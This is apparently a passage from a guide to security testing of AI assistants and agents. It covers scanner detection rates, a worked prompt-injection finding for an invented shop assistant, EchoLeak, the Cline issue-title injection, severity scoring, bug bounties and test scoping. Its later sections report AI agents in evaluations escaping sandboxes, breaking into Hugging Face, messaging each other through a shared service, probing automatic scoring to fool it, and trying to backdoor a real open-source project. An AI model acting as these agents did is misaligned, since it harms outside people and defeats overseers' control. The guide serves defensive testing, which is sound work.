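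Two of the static scanners did much worse on newly uploaded files than on the test set. ModelScan's detection rate fell from 89% on the test set to 29% on the 41 new malicious models, and PickleScan's fell from 94% to 56%. ModelAudit's fell only from 98% to 93%, and Fickling's rose from 2% to 80%. The comparison favours ModelShield because it had found all 41 models, but it suggests that a scanner's results on known files can differ greatly from its results on new ones.

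Most of the malicious models were probably not serious attacks. Ali and Case describe only two of the first 41, and two of the next 105, as real-world malware. One of these, the 10.2 kB file, would have given an attacker remote control of the computer. It had 108 downloads in the three days before ModelShield flagged it, and none of the hub's scanners had detected it.

Companies that sell scanners publish much larger numbers. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports that a scan of 4.47 million model versions found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. These are flags rather than confirmed attacks, so they cannot be compared with the 41 or the 23. If 1.4% of the 51,700 models were malicious, as in Ali and Case's sample, there would be about 730, but Protect AI used a different scanner, so its share could be much higher or lower.

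## Demonstrating impact safely

A scanner's flag or an odd reply from the bicycle shop's assistant suggests a weakness, but the shop still has to decide how urgently to fix it. A proof of concept helps by demonstrating, in a limited way, that the flaw has a real consequence, such as an invented customer's address arriving in the wrong mailbox. The tester has to show this without harming anyone. In 2026, tests at OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute reached outside people and organisations that had not agreed to take part.

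### Why a strange reply is weak evidence

Suppose the assistant answers a test ticket with "Administrator mode is on" and a list of five home addresses. This reply alone does not prove a breach. The shop's software may have no administrator mode. The model may have made up the addresses, since it can easily generate plausible streets and postcodes, or it may have repeated addresses the tester typed earlier in the conversation.

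Dummy data can rule out these explanations. If the tester puts a marker in an invented customer's address and the marker turns up in another customer's conversation, the data has moved between accounts, and the tool log should show how.

Sometimes the reply is itself the harm, as when the car dealer's chatbot quotes a price. The reply alone doesn't show how serious the harm is, because that depends on facts outside the conversation. OWASP, for example, tells testers to ask whether such a quote would be legally binding.

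### One finding about the support assistant

In this invented example, the tester works on a copy of the shop's system. A filter screens tickets for injected instructions but does not check delivery notes.

| Part of the finding | What the tester writes |
|---|---|
| Entry point | The delivery note that a customer types at checkout |
| Conditions | The attacker places an order, opens a ticket about it and knows or guesses another order number. Nobody else has to do anything. |
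| Boundary crossed | One customer's text caused the assistant to fetch another customer's order and send details outside the shop |
| Consequence | An invented customer's name and home address arrived in a mailbox the tester controls |
| Success rate | 12 of 200 runs (6%); none of 50 runs with a harmless note |
| Configuration | The production model, system prompt, permissions and settings, with their hashes; ticket filter on |
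| Evidence | The tool log and the mail server's record for each successful run |
| Cause | The order tool accepts any order number, and the email tool accepts any recipient |
| Retest | After the fix, no address left the system in 200 runs, and both tools refused every unauthorised request the tester sent directly |

The conditions an attack requires matter as much as its consequence. An attacker can guess thousands of order numbers if the shop assigns them in sequence, but would first need to get one from somewhere else if they are long and random. The tester can prove that the route works with one invented address, then use the tool's permissions to determine how many real addresses it would expose, without downloading thousands of records.

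The shop fixes the flaw by making the order tool take the customer's identity from the login and limiting the email tool to the address on that account. Suppose that in the retest, the model still calls the order tool for the other customer's order in 11 of the 200 runs, and the tool blocks each call. The shop has stopped the data exposure but not the injection, so the finding should stay open with a lower severity.

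The direct requests to the tools are the best evidence that the fix works. Even if 200 injections all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, by the rule of three. The tester should also confirm that customers can still ask about their own orders.

The finding needs enough detail for the shop's developers to reproduce it, but the exact test text can go in a separate document with restricted access, because managers don't need that text to decide on the budget for a fix.

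### EchoLeak and the exposure of company data

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), researchers at Aim Labs contacted Microsoft about it in January 2025. Microsoft finished the patch in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June.

*EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes a flaw in Copilot that could have let an attacker without an account at a company extract its data by sending a single email. The flaw was "zero-click", meaning that the recipient did not have to click on anything. The attack had to get past several defences in turn, so a tester who had only got Copilot to write something odd, or had only beaten a single filter, would not have known whether data could leave the company.

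*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) compares EchoLeak with a dozen earlier attacks on other products. All of them combined access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. The shop's assistant can also access private data through the order tool, read an attacker's text in tickets and send data out through the email tool. A tester can use this combination to decide which odd replies to pursue first.

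TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes the researchers who found EchoLeak as saying that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. In the shop's finding, the delivery note is the equivalent of that email.

SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that, according to Microsoft, nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks and customers did not need to act. A proof of concept shows what an attacker could have done, so a finding should separate this from any evidence of a real attack.

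### Cline and the tampered release

With the coding tool Cline, an injection flaw led to a tampered software package. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) gives this order of events:

- 21 December 2025: Cline's developers set up an AI agent to sort the issues that people post on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could post one, and the agent could run commands.
- 1 January 2026: Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported privately that instructions in an issue's title could take over the agent and eventually give an attacker the credentials for publishing Cline.
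- 9 February: Cline had not acted on the report, so Khan published it. The developers removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing the credentials. They deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active.
- 17 February: Someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. About eight hours later, the developers released a corrected version and revoked the token.

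The tampered version installed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on the computers of people who had not asked for it. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads, but as with LiteLLM, this is not a count of victims. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

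Cline considers the impact low because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and the rest of the package was unchanged. That fairly describes the damage, but an attacker could have used the same token to deliver password-stealing malware, as in the attacks on LiteLLM. A severity rating should reflect what the access made possible, and testers can record the actual damage separately in the finding.

Khan's proof of concept may also have helped the attacker. According to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, the attacker found it in public view before Khan meant to publish it. Testers should therefore keep a working demonstration in private storage and, where possible, run it on a private copy of the project.

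Cline's mistake with the token is also a reason to retest carefully. The developers had checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the exposed token did not appear there. They now test whether an old credential still works. If the shop revokes a key after a finding, the tester should try it and confirm that the server rejects it.

### What a severity score leaves out

EchoLeak has a CVSS score of 9.3 out of 10. The base score depends on how an attacker reaches the system, how complex the attack is, and whether it needs an account or a victim's help. It also depends on the loss of confidentiality, integrity (whether someone can alter data) and availability. EchoLeak suits this scheme well because a stranger could use it over a network to obtain confidential data without the victim clicking anything.

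CVSS has no field for a success rate. The closest is attack complexity, which can only be low or high. In version 3.1, low complexity means that an attacker can expect repeatable success, and testers could reasonably disagree about whether 6% qualifies. The choice makes a large difference to the shop's finding:

| Attack complexity | CVSS 3.1 score | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.5 | High |
| High | 5.9 | Medium |

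Both scores assume a serious loss of confidentiality, no special access, and no effect on integrity or availability. "Low" seems the better choice because an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 46% chance of succeeding. Whichever the tester chooses, the report should give the measured rate beside the score. Version 4.0 has optional fields for whether attackers can automate an attack and how well the system recovers, but these do not change the score.

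For agents, OWASP tells testers to consider how much the agent can do without approval, whether the effect persists across sessions, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can undo it. The injection in the shop's finding would be more severe if it also left a false case note, because the note could affect later tickets.

The 2025 draft of OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) combines a CVSS score with a rating of the agent's characteristics, including its autonomy, tools, memory and unpredictability. This can help a company with many agents decide which to fix first. But the rating mostly describes the agent and not the particular flaw, so it could add the same amount to the score for an attack that works 6% of the time as for one that works 60% of the time.

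### What bug bounties pay for

Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders who report security flaws. Their rules generally treat an injection as a security flaw only if it has a consequence beyond an odd answer:

| Company | Approach in rules published up to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Google | Pays for attacks that take unwanted actions in a victim's account or leak the victim's data; sends complaints about a model's content elsewhere |
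| Microsoft | Excludes Copilot injections that have no security effect on anyone except the attacker |
| OpenAI | Excludes the content of model responses from its security bounty unless the report shows a further, verifiable security effect |
| Anthropic | Handles software flaws separately from jailbreaks, and has paid for jailbreaks that work across many forbidden subjects |

Anthropic's jailbreak bounty is different because it treats a forbidden answer as the harm, so a researcher does not have to show that data was stolen. Under the first three programs, a report that "the assistant ignored its instructions" would probably earn nothing, while the shop's finding with the invented address would have a much better case for a reward. Companies change these rules often, so a tester should read the current version before starting.

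A vendor can dismiss a flaw even after it has been demonstrated. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that all three companies paid for injection flaws in their AI agents. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, at first dismissed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce, but later paid $500.

Reporting an attack's success rate helps prevent such disputes. The shop attack works 6% of the time, so if someone tried it five times, there would be about a 73% chance that every attempt failed. If the report gives the rate and the exact configuration, the reviewer can work out how many attempts to make.

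### Permission, scope and isolation

The tester needs written permission from the owner of every system the test will touch. The shop can authorise an attack on its own test copy, but not on its email provider or the order tool supplier's servers. In many countries, testing a system without permission is a crime even if the tester means well.

The permission should name the systems, accounts and dates in scope, as well as the actions that are off limits. It should also say who can stop the test. For the shop, sensible stop conditions would be:

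- a message reaches a real person;
- real customer data appears in a log;
- the assistant or a testing agent contacts a system that is not on the list;
- monitoring raises an alert that nobody on duty can explain.

The person on duty should be able to stop the test immediately, without a manager's approval. The tester should end each line of attack once they have proved its consequence.

Isolation also needs testing. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic told its models they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with the company that ran the evaluation, the environment was connected, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. Before starting, the shop's tester should try to reach an outside address from inside the test machine and confirm that the connection fails, even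 if the prompt or contract states that the machine is isolated.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards and put the agents in isolated sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could still install software through a shared internal service. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

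There had been plenty of warnings:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents leave each other messages on the shared service, and some use it to reach the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads staff to the evaluation; they advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that someone has taken administrator control of the service, and they take it offline |
| 7 July | The cyber evaluations resume |
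| 11 to 13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible |

A stop condition for activity outside the sandbox would have applied on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Resuming on 7 July was also risky, because staff had blocked the known routes out but did not yet understand how the agents were working together.

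The sandbox was only as secure as the service all the agents shared. If the shop's test copy uses the same mail server or package cache as the live system, the tester has to treat that server or cache as a possible way out of the sandbox. Separate test runs should not be able to write to the same place unless the test includes communication between agents.

The tasks themselves were another cause. The benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated through these messages and about 700 joined the attack.

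The two accounts differ about the purpose of the attack. OpenAI describes it as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who examined about 1,300 transcripts, think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could fool it. In either case, the agents were trying to pass by a route the testers had not intended. Testers should therefore confirm that each task has a solution and let an agent stop when it cannot find one.

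OpenAI also reports preliminary experiments in which its production software and system prompt cut the model's tendency to attack outside infrastructure to less than 1% of the original level. Turning safeguards off is a reasonable way to measure what a model can do, but the test environment then needs stronger barriers than the finished product would.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the open-source project

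The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem later that month, although its agents did not break out of their sandbox. AISI had given them internet access so they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' filters for cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to attack a simulated company network.

The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes how one agent chose the wrong target. A real software project's name matched a word in the exercise, so the agent wrongly concluded that the two were connected. It spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into software that one of that project's developers maintained, and used a second account to vouch for the code. A bystander warned that the code was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it.

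AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so it would be wrong to divide 17 by Mythos 5's 43 runs and report a 40% failure rate. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Willison writes that attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising" with internet access on and the filters off, but AISI had not expected anything so severe. It accepts that its setup partly enabled the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules. However, some agents went out of scope even when they had the instructions they needed.

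AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid real people or stay off other websites. Testers should include such instructions, but they may not be enough, because an agent that mistakes an outside project for part of the exercise could break them unknowingly. AISI now says that good containment should not depend on a model choosing to stay within its limits. The network should block every address the test does not need. If the shop's testing agent needs two package registries, the tester can allow only those two.

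Monitoring was the other weakness. The out-of-scope actions began on 25 July, but nobody noticed until general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July. Staff then ended all the runs within an hour. Reviewing the logs only at the end of the week would have been too late. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block such actions during an evaluation.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. It said the agents had exploited flaws in business software and reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) summarises both sides' accounts, which the Washington Post first reported.

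Anthropic confirmed an intrusion but said it involved only a "limited set" of sales, HR and IT systems. According to the company, Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before it gave up and turned to a supplier's. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

Both accounts of the time may be right, since Cathedral could have counted only the successful route and Anthropic the whole attempt. A finding should give both figures. Twelve hours is a good estimate of how long the supplier's software took to break into, but the days of failed attempts are useful evidence about Anthropic's own software.

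Anthropic says it has no evidence that anyone besides Cathedral exploited the flaws. Each company has a reason to favour its own account, because Cathedral sells security and Anthropic has a reputation to protect.

A company's permission may not be enough to test a supplier's software. The written scope should therefore say whether suppliers' software is included, whose permission that requires, and what the tester should do on reaching personal data. If the company hires a tester, the agreement should require the tester to stop at the first real record, save no more than is needed to prove access, and call the company that day. Planting a dummy record in each system might let the tester prove access without opening a real one.

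### Reporting the flaw to others

Unlike a flaw in the shop's own settings, a flaw in the order tool may affect every company that uses it. The tester should report it privately to the supplier, agree on a publication date, and tell the shop how to protect itself in the meantime. The EchoLeak researchers waited for Microsoft to fix the flaw before publishing. Khan published after 39 days because Cline had not acted. The developers then removed the vulnerable agent within half an hour, but publication had also alerted attackers to a token that was still active.

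If a test accidentally reaches outsiders, testers need to tell them too. AISI contacted GitHub before publishing its report and worked with the company to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had contacted.

Private reports can leave other users uninformed. In the cases that The Next Web describes, Anthropic, Google and GitHub assigned no CVE numbers and published no advisories for users of the vulnerable versions. Scanners therefore had no entry to match, and anyone who had pinned an old version might never learn of the flaw. Microsoft did assign EchoLeak a CVE number, although it had already fixed the service for every customer. A CVE number is more useful for software that customers must update themselves, so a tester who finds a flaw in the shop's order tool should ask the supplier for one, along with an advisory and a fix.
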